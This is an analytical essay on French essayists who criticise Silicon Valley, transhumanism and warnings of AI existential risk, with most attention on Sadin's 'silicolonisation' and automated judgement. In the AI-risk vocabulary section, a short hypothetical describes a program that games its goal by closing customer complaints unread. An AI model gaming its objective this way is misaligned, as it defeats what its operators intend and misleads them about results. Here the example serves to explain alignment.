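# French essayists on Silicon Valley, transhumanism and AI existential risk

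## The three writers and the ideas they attack

Éric Sadin, Jean-Michel Besnier and Olivier Rey are French writers who criticise the belief that digital technology can repair human life and the hope that it will carry people beyond the human condition. Their books on the subject date from 2009 onward. Their work is part of a wider French literature on transhumanism, the view that technology can and should radically extend human capacities and lifespan. A common French reading draws on this literature and also treats warnings that artificial intelligence could end humanity as part of the same Californian creed.

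Besnier is an academic philosopher. According to the Diocèse de Rouen's *M. Jean-Michel Besnier* (2016), he was born in Caen in 1950, has a doctorate in political science and held a Sorbonne chair in the philosophy of information and communication technologies. He is now professor emeritus. The Polytechnique Insights profile *Jean-Michel Besnier* adds that he spent about twenty years in a laboratory of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, and was a scientific director at the research ministry from 2009 to 2011.

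Rey, born in 1964, came to philosophy from mathematics. Musumeci (2016) reports in *Des chiffres et des lettres* that he graduated from the École polytechnique, the elite engineering school, later taught there, and worked in the mathematics section of the CNRS before moving to its philosophy section. His training in both fields matters to his polemics. In *L'avenir du transhumanisme*, a lecture at the Institut Diderot, a French think tank, Rey (2019) said that philosophers tend to believe implausible technical promises partly because universities keep science and letters apart.

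Sadin, born in 1967, is an independent essayist. According to *Éric Sadin*, a profile by CCCB Lab at Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, he teaches and does research in various cities and contributes to *Le Monde*, *Libération* and *Die Zeit*. His publisher, L'Échappée, counts ten essays on digital technology. In February 2025, while France hosted a world summit on AI, he launched a "counter-summit" in Paris. *Libération* (2025) noted that some see him as a prophet of doom and others as a clear-sighted whistleblower.

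Their main books on these subjects are:

| Year | Author | Title | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Besnier | *Demain les posthumains* | Tomorrow, the posthumans |
| 2009 | Sadin | *Surveillance globale* | Global surveillance |
| 2012 | Besnier | *L'homme simplifié* | Simplified man |
| 2013 | Sadin | *L'humanité augmentée* | Augmented humanity |
| 2014 | Rey | *Une question de taille* | A question of size |
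| 2016 | Sadin | *La silicolonisation du monde* | The silicolonisation of the world |
| 2016 | Besnier, with Laurent Alexandre | *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* | Do robots make love? |
| 2018 | Rey | *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme* | The lure and misfortune of transhumanism |
| 2018 | Sadin | *L'intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* | Artificial intelligence, or the issue of the century |
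| 2023 | Sadin | *La vie spectrale* | Spectral life |
| 2025 | Sadin | *Le désert de nous-mêmes* | The desert of ourselves |

"Silicolonisation" is Sadin's word for the worldwide adoption of Silicon Valley's economic model and outlook by countries that choose to import it.

### What an essayist offers as evidence

In France an *essayiste* writes book-length arguments for the general reader. Trade houses publish these books without academic peer review, newspapers review them, and radio programmes invite the writers on. An essayist usually starts from a remark, a product or a novel, reads it as a sign of a wider state of mind, and looks for the origins of that state of mind.

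Rey ends his 2019 lecture with a characteristic story. Hillary Clinton, as First Lady, visits a village in Bangladesh where a foundation she sponsors helps women buy livestock with small loans. A villager asks her whether she has a cow. She doesn't, and doesn't need one, because someone brings her milk when she wants it. But if the supply chain between the cows and her refrigerator breaks, Rey says, the villager is better off than Clinton and than nearly all of his listeners. He concludes that people should have technology and also know how to do without it. He gives no figures on how fragile supply chains are. The story works if listeners recognise their own dependence in it, and Rey adds that he does not claim to possess the truth.

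He defends this way of writing in the interview with Musumeci. He grants that scientific language is more precise and rigorous than literary language, because its words carry a single meaning, but says literature aims at a different kind of accuracy, finding the right word for experiences that science cannot capture. Besnier opened his Institut Diderot lecture, *L’avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l’humain* (2023), by warning the audience that he would make no forecasts and would speak, as philosophers generally do, of representations, fantasies and speculations. The publisher's presentation of Sadin's *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025) describes the book as both a close analysis of generative AI and a manifesto.

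Evidence of this kind can show that an idea has spread and what its adherents hope to get from it, but it is little help in judging how likely a predicted event is. It also depends heavily on whom the essayist quotes, as the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, who was sympathetic to transhumanism, complained. In the January 2018 review *Humain, transhumain*, Deprez reports that Hottois wanted to discuss the movement's best theorists because its prophetic and commercial rhetoric invites "easy trials". In the preface to Hottois's book, readers are asked to study transhumanism for itself and not as the symptom of something else, which is mostly how Besnier and Rey treat it.

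Besnier (2026) nevertheless argues that the loud announcements deserve attention, because the public's hopes and fears determine which research people will accept and increasingly guide research policy. A prophecy can therefore direct money and laboratories whether or not it comes true. This is a sound reason to study hype, but it leaves open whether the quieter arguments behind the hype are any good.

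### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Rey defines transhumanism as a programme to combine every available technology to alter the human constitution itself, whereas earlier technology acted on the outside world. Transhumanists want stronger bodies and minds, new faculties, and an end to infirmity, ageing and perhaps death. Rey cites research by the historians Olivier Dard and Alexandre Moatti, who traced the word to the French engineer Jean Coutrot in the late 1930s, but the organised movement dates from the turn of the century. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Bostrom went on to direct the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil set up Singularity University in California in 2008.

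Much of the French dispute over transhumanism is about whether repairing humans can be distinguished from augmenting them. A frequent reply to the critics is that anyone who wears glasses is already an augmented human. A doctor in Besnier's audience made a similar argument, citing his own hip prosthesis, implants and stents. Besnier answered that such devices are repairs because they restore an ability that is normal for the species, whereas augmentation would add one the species lacks, such as echolocation obtained from bat genes. He conceded that a pacemaker is a harder case, but counted it as a repair because it only keeps an existing mechanism running. According to Deprez, Hottois thinks the distinction blurs because humans have always been technical beings and have no fixed nature to depart from.

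Posthumanism has several meanings. University departments use the word for a body of theory that stops treating humans as the centre of things, and Herbrechter (2025), in *Qui était l'humain*, warns against confusing this with transhumanism. Besnier encountered a related use in a 1999 lecture by the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, where posthumanism means a set of values meant to replace those of traditional humanism. When Besnier attacks posthumanism, he usually means the expectation or wish that something other than humans will succeed us. On his account, transhumanists look for signs of a transition towards an improved human, while posthumanists think about the point at which humanity gives way to something else. He adds that the two overlap wherever transhumanists try to bring that point about.

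The Singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes unforeseeable. Kurzweil is the best-known person to predict it.

### The vocabulary of AI risk

People who worry about advanced AI use a second set of terms. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a pandemic that kills everyone or a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control over them. It includes alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a company trains a program to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the program learns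 to close them unread. The number falls, but the customers don't get the help the company wanted to give them. Alignment researchers fear that AI systems far too capable for anyone to correct easily could fail in the same way.

Some people use the vocabularies of both transhumanism and AI risk. Bostrom, for example, co-founded the transhumanist association and is also among the best-known authors on the dangers of superintelligence. But transhumanism includes a claim about what people ought to want, whereas a person can think superintelligence and existential risk are possible and dread them.

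### Solutionism and the Californian ideology

Critics of Silicon Valley could draw on two existing concepts. One was solutionism, which the Belarus-born writer Evgeny Morozov named and attacked in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). In an excerpt printed in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Morozov describes it as the habit of recasting complex social situations as neat problems with computable solutions, or as processes that the right algorithm can optimise. He took the word from architecture and town planning, where it refers to a taste for grand, narrow answers to messy questions. He goes further than the familiar complaint that some problems resist quick fixes, arguing that much of what solutionists want to remove, such as inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity, is not a problem and often does some good.

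His example is online university courses. Start-ups offered lectures to hundreds of thousands of students who never met a teacher and who marked one another's work. At Coursera, Morozov reports, a student's grade was the average of marks from five random peers. Such courses solve a problem if education means delivering information, but if it means learning to think critically, they replace that aim with one that is easier to compute. Morozov quotes Adam Falk, then president of Williams College in Massachusetts, which had found that personal contact with professors predicted students' intellectual success better than their subject or grades did. One residential college is weak evidence about online teaching, and its president was hardly a neutral source. But Morozov's political point doesn't depend on that evidence. He argues that administrators short of money will choose whatever produces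 the most graduates per dollar, and that this cheap fix then takes support away from more demanding reforms.

Morozov accepts that many of the problems solutionists take up, including climate change, are real and urgent, and he does not recommend doing nothing about them. He objects to how solutionists frame these problems.

The older concept is the "Californian ideology", the name that two British media theorists, Barbrook and Cameron, gave in *The Californian Ideology* to a mixture of hippie bohemianism and business zeal they saw spreading from the American West Coast. Their essay appeared in 1995 and again in 1996 (Schneider 2023, *Polemic Becomes Canon*). They argued that two camps that had fought each other in the streets of Berkeley in 1969 came to share a creed through technological determinism, the belief that new machines will by themselves bring about a particular kind of society.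 The left-wing heirs of the sixties expected computer networks to create an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak without censorship. Free-market conservatives expected an electronic marketplace without government. Adherents of the Californian ideology believed in both without examining either.

Barbrook and Cameron answered the market half of the creed with the industry's own history. For its first twenty years the internet depended almost entirely on money from the American federal government, and military contracts had supported Californian technology firms for decades. Their argument was strong because they tested a claim the believers made about themselves against public facts. They also complained that Europeans were quick to copy the latest American fashion, and that artists and academics were already imitating the "post-human" philosophers of the Extropian movement, an early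 transhumanist group. French critics would develop both remarks at length.

### Laurent Alexandre

Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and businessman, is the public face of these ideas in France. He founded the medical website Doctissimo, which sold for 140 million euros, and then bought a genome-sequencing company, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*. He published his book *La mort de la mort* ("The death of death") in 2011. More than a million people have watched a talk in which he predicts lives of a thousand years. CNRS News has called him "a zealous apostle" of transhumanism. But in another Quotidien du Médecin article, *Selon le Dr Laurent Alexandre*, he distanced himself from transhumanist theses while still predicting that technology would push life expectancy towards immortality.

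Besnier has often debated with Alexandre and wrote the 2016 book with him. He is troubled most by the way Alexandre presents the future as leaving no choice. People either board the train of artificial intelligence or stay on the platform as the "chimpanzees of the future". Besnier also recalls hearing Alexandre tell someone who did not wish to be immortal that this proved the person was depressed, and he asks what anyone can do with such arguments. Rey (2020) is harsher, calling Alexandre a propagandist in *Le serpenteau transhumaniste* and criticising his description of the brain as a computer made of meat. Rey writes that engineers once called computers electronic brains, and that transhumanists have since reversed the metaphor and taken it literally, as if a brain could be upgraded with new parts.

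Alexandre is easy to argue against, but an argument that works against him may not apply at all to the people who warn about superintelligence. He promises benefits, while they mostly predict a disaster and ask for precautions.

### From transhumanism to AI risk

French writers have grouped transhumanist promises with warnings about AI. Deprez sets Kurzweil's prediction of immortal humans by 2045 beside Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, and asks how either differs from a religious prophecy. An article in La Vie des idées (2025) urges readers to abandon the "ideologies" of artificial intelligence and the Singularity, arguing that they project us into a fantasy future. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others have publicly warned that AI could kill the human race. In an interview for DirectIndustry e-magazine's *Artificial intelligence, transhumanism, post-humanity*,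 Besnier took this to mean that people might dehumanise themselves, whereas AI safety researchers who speak of extinction mean that everyone would die.

Besnier and Rey may be right about why some people want to escape the human condition, and Sadin may be right about how an economic model spreads. Whether an advanced AI system could escape human control seems to be a separate question, with no obvious connection to a person's attitude to immortality. Does the criticism of transhumanism also apply to arguments about AI risk, and if so, to which of their premises?

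## How Silicon Valley's model spreads, according to Sadin

Sadin's *La silicolonisation du monde* is mostly about business and government. He wants to explain why countries remodel their economies on Silicon Valley without having been conquered. Readers who regard warnings about AI as another Californian import can find in the book a theory of how such imports spread, although Sadin developed it to explain start-ups and the trade in personal data.

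### From promoters to ministries

In *World Siliconization*, an English extract from the book, Sadin says the process begins with people and institutions that promote Silicon Valley's way of doing business as the future of every economy. They include industrialists, most economists, universities, think tanks, lobbyists, management theorists and the magazines that put start-up founders on their covers. Politicians and senior officials conclude that their country must adapt, then spend public money on local "valleys", business parks and incubators where young companies can set up and meet partners. Eventually, the "spirit of Silicon Valley" becomes part of how public institutions work.

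Sadin gives politicians the central role in spreading Silicon Valley's model. In his view they know what they are doing, and left and right agree on it. He rejects the common excuse that they are out of their depth and lag behind the engineers.

Sadin calls silicolonisation a self-colonisation because the will comes from inside the country. Its leaders think the Californian model is valid everywhere and use it to measure the health of their own economy, so they import it without being forced. In colonisation by force, as he describes it, a foreign power seized territory, imposed its own order on an existing one and exploited the land and its people to enrich itself. The inhabitants resisted, or cooperated because they had something to gain. Sadin finds silicolonisation striking in France, once a major colonial power, which in his view now submits with enthusiasm and dismantles legal and political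 achievements that had inspired other countries.

To explain the enthusiasm for Silicon Valley's model, Sadin turns to the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who proposed an "epidemiology of representations" in *La contagion des idées* (1996). Sperber explains large social facts by following ideas as they pass from one mind to another. Sadin borrows the idea that small psychological mechanisms, repeated across a population, can produce a worldwide movement. But Sperber also holds that people rebuild an idea each time they receive it, so they rarely copy it exactly. Sadin, by contrast, thinks countries deceive themselves when they believe they are adapting Silicon Valley's model, because they only add a "local tonality" to a structure that stays the same.

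The way an idea spreads also doesn't show whether it is true. The germ theory of disease passed from one laboratory to the next too, and it is correct. If French officials got their confidence in start-ups from California, that confidence may still be justified. So may the fear of superintelligence, if people in France learned it from Californians.

Sadin also borrows from Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique who wrote about colonisation and the struggles against it. Fanon linked colonial rule to mental illness through what it took away from people. Sadin sees two such losses today. Societies lose the power to deliberate together about a development that its promoters call inevitable, and individuals lose their autonomy of judgement because Silicon Valley's business depends on neutralising their capacity to decide freely. He calls the resulting condition "psycho-siliconism" and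 says that it belongs on the list of new mental illnesses, affecting both Silicon Valley and the people who long to imitate it.

The comparison with Fanon is weak because Fanon treated patients in a hospital in colonial Algeria, while Sadin diagnoses a whole culture from a distance. Sadin also offers the diagnosis in place of an argument. A mayor may want an incubator because the local factory has closed and she hopes it will bring jobs. She may be wrong about the jobs, but calling her hope a syndrome is not evidence of that.

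### The cockerel and the eagle

Sadin's French example is La French Tech, a label that committees of experts award to local start-up clusters with the aim of rivalling Silicon Valley. Its logo is a red cockerel, which Sadin thinks looks as if it was made with a 1990s graphics program. He asks whether the dated logo is an unconscious admission that France cannot really compete. He then turns the logo into a fable in the style of La Fontaine, in which the cockerel never becomes an eagle and the eagle eats it.

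According to Sadin, the public investment bank Bpifrance had a budget of 600 million euros for supporting start-ups and French Tech companies when the state created it in 2012. In the English extract, the budget then rises to "1.4 million euros per year in 2016", which must be a slip, presumably for 1.4 billion. With that correction, the figures suggest that the state committed itself heavily within a few years. They don't show what the companies did with the money. Sadin's thesis is about businesses such as firms that sell browsing histories, but a start-up can also be a firm that develops a cancer drug.

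He also quotes Paul-François Fournier of Bpifrance, who told *Libération* in January 2016 that "it is necessary to adapt to whatever Silicon Valley does". Sadin uses the remark to express the political class's conviction, although Fournier spoke as a bank executive. A believer in the Californian model would say this, but so would someone who dislikes the model and fears that France will be poorer without it. The quotation supports Sadin's account only if Fournier was a believer, because Sadin argues that countries import the model for its supposed truth.

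Later French policy looks more like a response to worries about competition. At a 2021 hearing of the Assemblée nationale on digital sovereignty, the deputy Philippe Latombe asked about a Bpifrance fund called "French Tech Souveraineté". Through the French Tech 2030 programme, Mission French Tech (2023) offered tailored support, including money, to about a hundred especially innovative companies, and cited particularly strong international competition as the reason. In April 2026, the chairman of another parliamentary commission asked Bpifrance how it was strengthening French Tech and how one could spot future digital champions (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2026). Sadin was right that public support would last, but the officials who provide it talk at least as much about not depending on others as about following California.

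An anecdote by Fred Turner, an American historian of Silicon Valley's culture, is better evidence for the desire Sadin describes. *Les larmes amères de la Silicon Valley* (Turner, 2015) recounts a pessimistic lecture on American technoculture that Turner gave at a research school in Paris in December 2014. A colleague had warned him that French audiences were very critical, but what this audience criticized was his pessimism. Its members were hopeful about the technology and distressed about the state of France. This was a single, academic audience, but its hopes cannot have come from the visiting Californian, who was arguing against such optimism. The episode also suggests a cause that isn't psychiatric, which is that people who think their own country is failing look for a model elsewhere.

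### Technoliberalism and the sale of guidance

Sadin uses "technoliberalism" to mean an economy that seeks profit by guiding ever more of daily life through digital systems. In *La silicolonización del mundo*, a review of the Spanish edition, Negro (2019) explains how Sadin traces it to ordinary liberalism. Businesses have always looked for new markets, and sensors and algorithms now let them extend that search into private life, where any gesture a device can record may become a chance to sell something. Sadin concludes that the data economy covers all of life and has no natural limit.

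For example, the maker of an ordinary bathroom scale earns money once, from the sale. The maker of a connected scale can receive each reading, notice that the owner is gaining weight, recommend a diet product for a commission and check the next month whether the owner followed the advice, so it also profits from what the owner does after buying the scale. Solutionism helps this model spread, because a company that has persuaded people to see tiredness or a slow journey as a technical problem can charge them for a continuing solution.

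Sadin gave similar examples to the journalist Andrés Criscaut in an interview that IHU Unisinos (2018) republished. Amazon shows people books that match their past behaviour, and Facebook encourages them to make "low cost" friends. A digital assistant reminds its owner of a meeting, or detects dandruff and recommends a shampoo. Criscaut objected that every new medium has had its detractors, including cinema, radio and even books. Sadin answered that he could switch off a television advertisement, whereas connected devices watch and listen to their users and fit the message to each of them. This difference does give companies better means of influence than before, but his examples don't show how often people obey. In 2025 he extended the argument to chatbots, telling Libération that they will interpret how each person speaks and choose the words most likely to touch that person, mainly to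 get people to buy things.

According to Negro, Sadin describes a reality adjusted to each user's tastes, which resists their wishes less and less and makes them feel like a king. Sadin says this is neither deception nor manipulation. That makes the harm harder to identify, since someone who gets a shampoo that works has little to complain about. Sadin thinks the harm is to politics, which he defines as people's free capacity to decide things in common while disagreeing, and which he thinks technoliberals want to be rid of. If software sets the bus timetable by predicting demand, for instance, nobody has to hold a meeting where residents of an outlying estate can argue that they deserve a bus whether or not it fills. Sadin also cites Hannah Arendt, who regarded the suppression of spontaneity as a main feature of totalitarianism. Negro considers this the book's most important contribution.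 The bus example supports a more modest claim, that automation can remove a decision from public argument without anyone having voted for that, whereas a totalitarian state also forbids the meeting.

Sadin uses history to explain how a region that promised to free the individual came to sell guidance. *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin* (Pizarro Contreras, 2021) traces his account from the hippies and the first personal computers to the internet businesses of the 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American security policy encouraged the mass collection of data, and Google, then a rising start-up, became central to it. The smartphone followed in 2007 and opened a market for applications that tailor products to each user. In this account, the attacks and the smartphone matter as much as any belief. The account is more convincing for being less tidy, though it fits poorly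 with the thesis that the model spreads because people believe in it.

### A silicon bible

Sadin describes the promoters of Silicon Valley's model as missionaries. They spread a "silicon bible" and preach a "Franciscan" dogma, a pun on San Francisco, at TED conferences. He casts experts as priests who confirm the gospel with slides, and says the listeners' belief in salvation rests on vague suppositions.

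Part of Sadin's account only describes a style. A product launch has a stage, a speaker and a promise, like a church service, but so does a party conference. Sadin also explains how the model spreads. He claims that no industrial movement has ever relied so much on conjecture and so little on established results, and that the gurus' visions make up for the missing results. In his account, these visions relieve people's anxiety about the future and push sceptics to the margins, and investment and policy follow.

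The historical claim is doubtful, since British investors in the 1840s put fortunes into railways that nobody ever built. Investing on conjecture doesn't require faith either. A venture capitalist can expect most of her companies to fail and still invest in all of them, because one large success will pay for the rest. Belief would be a better explanation if people kept to the model after it had disappointed them, and there is some evidence that governments did. In 2000 the European Union adopted the Lisbon strategy, which was meant to make it the world's most dynamic economy by 2010. The strategy fell well short of that, and France set up La French Tech a few years later. But a government that merely feared being left behind might have done the same.

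*El nomos digital y el nuevo orden mundial*, an academic study, takes the religious reading further. It treats Silicon Valley's worldview as a political theology that promises a technical solution to a coming crisis of civilisation. It also describes this theology as invisible, and as more powerful the more invisible it is. That claim can't be tested, because finding no trace of the theology would count as proof of its strength. Sadin's version is better because it rests on slides, slogans and budgets, which researchers can at least examine.

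### Can a country colonise itself?

Sadin concedes that his account lacks most of what people ordinarily mean by colonisation, such as an army or a foreign governor. He means the loss of the power to decide. Others use the same vocabulary for a different complaint. OFCE's *La décolonisation numérique de l'Europe* ("The Digital Decolonisation of Europe", 2022), the record of a seminar at Sciences Po, belongs to a series about the place of public authority in Europe. Europeans who object to depending on American companies use the metaphor in nearly its old sense, in which foreigners profit from someone else's territory. Sadin's complaint would stand even if every one of the companies were French. In his view, French technology companies that grew to rival the American ones would only complete the process.

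Sadin writes that France colonises itself, but the "self" in this metaphor is weak because it merges the people who decide with the people who live with the decision. Officials, investors and founders choose the model and often gain from it. A delivery rider whose hours depend on an algorithm, or a patient whose hospital buys a new system, did not choose it. Local elites also cooperated with the colonisers in older colonies, and nobody would say that their farmworkers had colonised themselves. If the adopters are willing and other people bear the harm, domestic politics may describe the situation better than colonisation does.

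Sadin's thesis would be weaker if French institutions had adopted Silicon Valley's vocabulary and little else, because the last step in his chain would fail. Opinions Libres' *Comment faire évoluer la French Tech* reports that Carlos Diaz, who worked with start-ups in San Francisco, argued in March 2018 that the French Tech label was mostly public relations. The thesis would also be weaker if French start-ups differed fundamentally from Californian ones. Marion Flécher has studied the French scene at length, and Startup-Book's *Silicon Valley and Europe* says her book describes the differences perfectly. One is that France tried to call itself a "start-up nation", whereas people in Silicon Valley never felt the need to do the same.

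European law also suggests that Europe had not fully adopted the Californian outlook. In 2016, the year Sadin's book appeared, the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts what companies may do with personal data.

Sadin has a reply to each of these. He argues that public relations spread the creed, that local differences are surface "tonality", and that a law regulating the data trade also accepts that trade. Any one of these replies may be right, but together they let him count imitation as evidence for his thesis without ever counting variation against it. To make the thesis testable, he would need to say in advance how different a country would have to be before he stopped calling it a colony.

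### Dependence and law as rival explanations

The economist Cédric Durand, who published *Techno-féodalisme* in 2020, agrees with Sadin about how the spread began. According to Darcillon's summary in *Digital Serfs* (2023), an ideology that grew out of the counterculture won over much of the American political class and became a "Silicon Valley consensus". In Durand's account, the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a free-market think tank, allied itself with veterans of the counterculture such as Stewart Brand, and the Clinton administration based its growth strategy on their ideas in the 1990s. The Lisbon strategy then brought a version of the model to Europe. Durand thinks the Europeans copied a myth, because their version favoured free competition and led to less public funding for research. Public money had helped to build Silicon Valley, as Barbrook and Cameron had already pointed out.

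Durand's explanation then departs from Sadin's. A digital company's main assets are data and software, which it can extend to millions more users at little extra cost. The largest companies therefore become monopolies that users depend on, and they collect rents, which are income from controlling something others need. An Uber driver, for example, is legally independent but cannot set the fare or the length of the ride. Durand compares this with feudalism, in which peasants were not free to leave the land and the lord lived off their dependence without organising their work.

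A Paris taxi driver who thinks Silicon Valley is a fraud may still have to join the platform because his customers are there. Sadin's theory of contagion has difficulty explaining this, but Durand's theory explains it easily. Durand also relies on evidence that others can check. According to Nueva Sociedad, which interviewed him, he studies how the large technology companies invest, their profit margins and the ways they appropriate knowledge along global supply chains. His comparison with feudalism is less secure. Darcillon asks whether it implies that the system is heading for a crisis like the one that ended feudalism, and notes that Durand doesn't address this explicitly. In one historian's account, the lords brought on that crisis by spending their income on war and display, whereas technology companies invest enormous sums in data centres.

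Sébastien Broca, in *Pris dans la toile* (2025), explains the same rise through the law. He compares France with the United States, using a thousand documents, from court judgments to tweets. Olivier Alexandre (not Laurent Alexandre, the transhumanist surgeon) summarizes the argument in a 2026 review, *Les ruses de la raison numérique*. In the 1990s, programmers who feared censorship joined forces with lawyers, internet entrepreneurs and politicians such as Al Gore. They won strong protection for online speech, which came to cover computer code as well. They also helped establish that companies hosting content would have only limited liability for it, and that network operators would have to treat all traffic alike. These rules were meant to protect users from the state, the telephone companies and the film and record industries, but they also protected small firms that later became Google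 and Facebook.

Broca's history includes opponents of the industry who helped it win without having to believe in a silicon bible. Sadin's chain leaves them out. Civil liberties groups fought regulators for their own good reasons, and the industry benefited. People who later left the industry and denounced it proposed alternatives such as the messaging service Signal, which have not weakened the largest companies.

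Olivier Alexandre admires Broca's book but objects to its method. He argues that Broca treats the technology industry as a set of texts, in which a tweet can count as much as a judgment, and that this makes events look more systematic than they were. He also objects that the term "big tech" suggests a stable group of dominant companies, although Kodak, Nokia, BlackBerry and Yahoo all fell. These criticisms apply more strongly to Sadin, who relies on slogans and a logo, while Broca draws on a thousand documents.

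Durand and Broca explain more than Sadin does about how the companies gained their power and why people find it hard to leave them. But Sadin says more about French officials who praised the Californian model before any French company depended on it.

### What reviewers object to

Academic reviewers have often accepted Sadin's diagnosis but criticised how he reaches it. Negro writes that Sadin repeats his warnings about algorithms and the sale of life almost like a mantra, and that the book can seem nostalgic. He is more troubled by its remedy, which is for readers to refuse to buy certain products. Sadin claims that this refusal has great political and even civilisational importance. Negro calls this an idealist illusion because it treats citizens as mere consumers, which is what Sadin accuses Silicon Valley of doing. The remedy also doesn't fit Sadin's theory, because if governments drive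 silicolonisation with public money, a boycott of connected scales doesn't stop them.

The philosopher Jesús Ayala-Colqui objects to Sadin's central concept, "technoliberalism". Thomas Malaby had already used the word in 2009, in a study of Linden Lab, the company behind the virtual world Second Life, for a mixture of distrust of authority from above and faith in technology. In *La apuesta política de Silicon Valley*, Ayala-Colqui (2022) argues that Sadin's version is neoliberalism with newer technology. He also finds Sadin's analysis abstract because it never deals with the relation between owners of capital and their workers. His own alternative, "cyber-liberalism", centres on an automated market and a subject who must constantly improve himself through technology. It is at least as abstract as Sadin's concept, but his point about class bears directly on the problem with the word "self".

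Maxime Ouellet, who teaches in Montreal, reached a similar verdict on two later books, in which Sadin describes a "tyrant individual" and calls for people to withdraw into publicly supported collectives. In *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d'Éric Sadin*, Ouellet (2023) says one can only agree with the diagnosis, but he finds no social classes in Sadin's analysis and notes that the collectives would need help from a state that Sadin never examines. He ends by recommending that readers turn to another author to avoid Sadin's "pretentious" prose. The complaint about the state is less fair to the 2016 book, where politicians are central, but even there Sadin describes what officials believe and says very little about what they stand to gain.

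Fieldwork in Silicon Valley gives a different picture from the keynote speeches. La Vie des idées (2023) reviewed a study by a sociologist who had interviewed and observed people there. The developers in the study work under stress, worry about their market value and see many of their projects fail. Only a minority are geniuses. The creed may therefore be weaker in Silicon Valley than among its admirers abroad.

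Sadin's account still has real strengths. The introduction to a later interview, published by IHU Unisinos (2022), credits him with studying digital devices together with the economic and political conditions that produce them. Pizarro Contreras contrasts him with Jacques Ellul, the French thinker who held that technology develops by its own logic, independently of politics and the economy. Sadin holds people responsible. If the model spreads because ministers, bankers and university presidents choose it, they could have chosen otherwise, and voters can ask them why they didn't. A minister who says that France has no alternative is then making a political claim that she should justify to the public.

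## What Sadin says AI does to human judgement

*La silicolonisation du monde* (2016) is about how countries give up their power to decide. In *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018), Sadin turned to how individuals do so. He argues that people are giving AI systems the authority to state what is true, and that the systems' statements then become recommendations and, after that, instructions.

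### From a statement to an instruction

In Sadin's account, older digital tools helped people store and handle information, and people decided what it meant. Newer systems interpret situations themselves and can detect things people have missed. For example, a bank's software can compare an applicant with thousands of past borrowers and estimate whether she will still be repaying in ten years. In an article for the Argentine newspaper Página/12, Sadin (2018) calls this ability an "aletheic" power, from *aletheia*, the ancient Greek word for truth as the reality behind appearances. He starts to write that the systems have this vocation, then corrects himself and says we give it to them.

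The next step depends on a distinction between exactness and truth, which Sadin explained in an interview with Carmona (2020). In his account, an exact statement aims to describe how things are, while people are also meant to adjust their behaviour to a truth. This is doubtful as a general claim, because a fact leads to an action only when someone also has an aim. "It is raining" may be true, but it obliges nobody to take an umbrella. Sadin's argument is stronger with that correction. When a bank's program refuses a loan, the refusal combines an estimate of risk with the bank's choice about how much risk to accept. The applicant sees only a result that looks like a fact about her. Sadin comes close to saying this in Jardinet (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, where he describes AI as a way of optimising any situation, and one that serves many private interests.

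The pressure to obey varies. A sports app suggests a food supplement, loan software prescribes a decision, and some workplace systems dictate the movements employees must make. Sadin calls this development the "injunctive turn" of technology. His 2016 book divided AI's powers differently. *La inteligencia artificial*, a Spanish extract from it (Sadin, 2019), lists the powers to interpret, to suggest and to act without human approval, as when trading programs buy and sell shares. The later version is more disturbing because a program that sets the pace in a warehouse directs people's work, whereas a trading program takes over a person's task.

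Automated hiring goes through all these stages. Cortes (2020), who interviewed Sadin for El País, retells an episode from the book. A woman applies for a job on her phone through a platform called Pymetrics. She has to tap the screen when a red dot appears, sing a tune and spell out the alphabet without stumbling. An animated penguin asks the questions. She neither sees nor hears another person, and soon afterwards she gets a notification that she is not fit for the next round.

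The platform measures things such as how fast the applicant tapped, and uses these measurements to label her unsuitable. The recruiter receives this label as a recommendation not to see her. If the employer no longer reads the files of rejected applicants, the recommendation has the effect of an order, because nobody is left to decide otherwise.

Sadin admits that this saves effort, but asks what happens if the woman stutters, or answers slowly because she thinks before she speaks. A recruiter in a hurry might reject her for the same reasons, and a well-designed test might treat her more fairly. But Sadin's case doesn't depend on such errors. He told Jardinet that even unbiased systems would go on stating truths for commercial ends, and that the neglected issue is the free exercise of judgement. The woman could not argue with the penguin as she could with a recruiter, who might change her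 mind during the conversation.

Sadin's argument is weakest where it moves from recommendation to instruction. The software doesn't force an employer to ignore the files, and a firm could use the test merely to choose whom to see first. Sadin calls this kind of cooperation between people and machines a "fable", and predicts that human assessment will count for less as the systems improve. He gives no figures on how often recruiters overrule the software. There is still good reason to expect what he predicts, because a recruiter who follows the system can blame it for a bad hire, while one who overrules it will have to explain the mistake herself.

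Sadin says little about who can avoid such systems. Arroyo (2025), in *Éric Sadin y la inteligencia artificial como desafío mayor de la contemporaneidad*, finds his descriptions clear but general, and notes that Sadin does not consider how the technology affects unequal societies. In hiring, for example, an applicant whose uncle knows the director might never have to face the system.

He is less convincing on medicine. He denied to Cortes that medicine would gain most from automated diagnosis, saying the pandemic had shown that hospitals needed beds, space and equipment. They may need those things and better diagnoses too. Yet in the 2016 book he had reported that some insurers thought IBM's Watson system already surpassed doctors. IBM sold its Watson health business in 2022, after disappointing results. Sadin warns both that people will obey machines because they are so good and that the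 machines are worse than their makers claim. These are separate dangers, because people who trust an overrated system will make mistakes even if they would have nothing left to decide with an excellent one.

### What ChatGPT changed

In 2016 Sadin did not take creative machines very seriously. The extract mentions a Japanese program that helped to write a short novel, and pictures "painted" by Google's algorithms, which he found psychedelic and of no interest. He called such feats a kind of folklore. He wrote that AI mattered for its ability to surpass people in specific tasks, rather than to copy their imagination.

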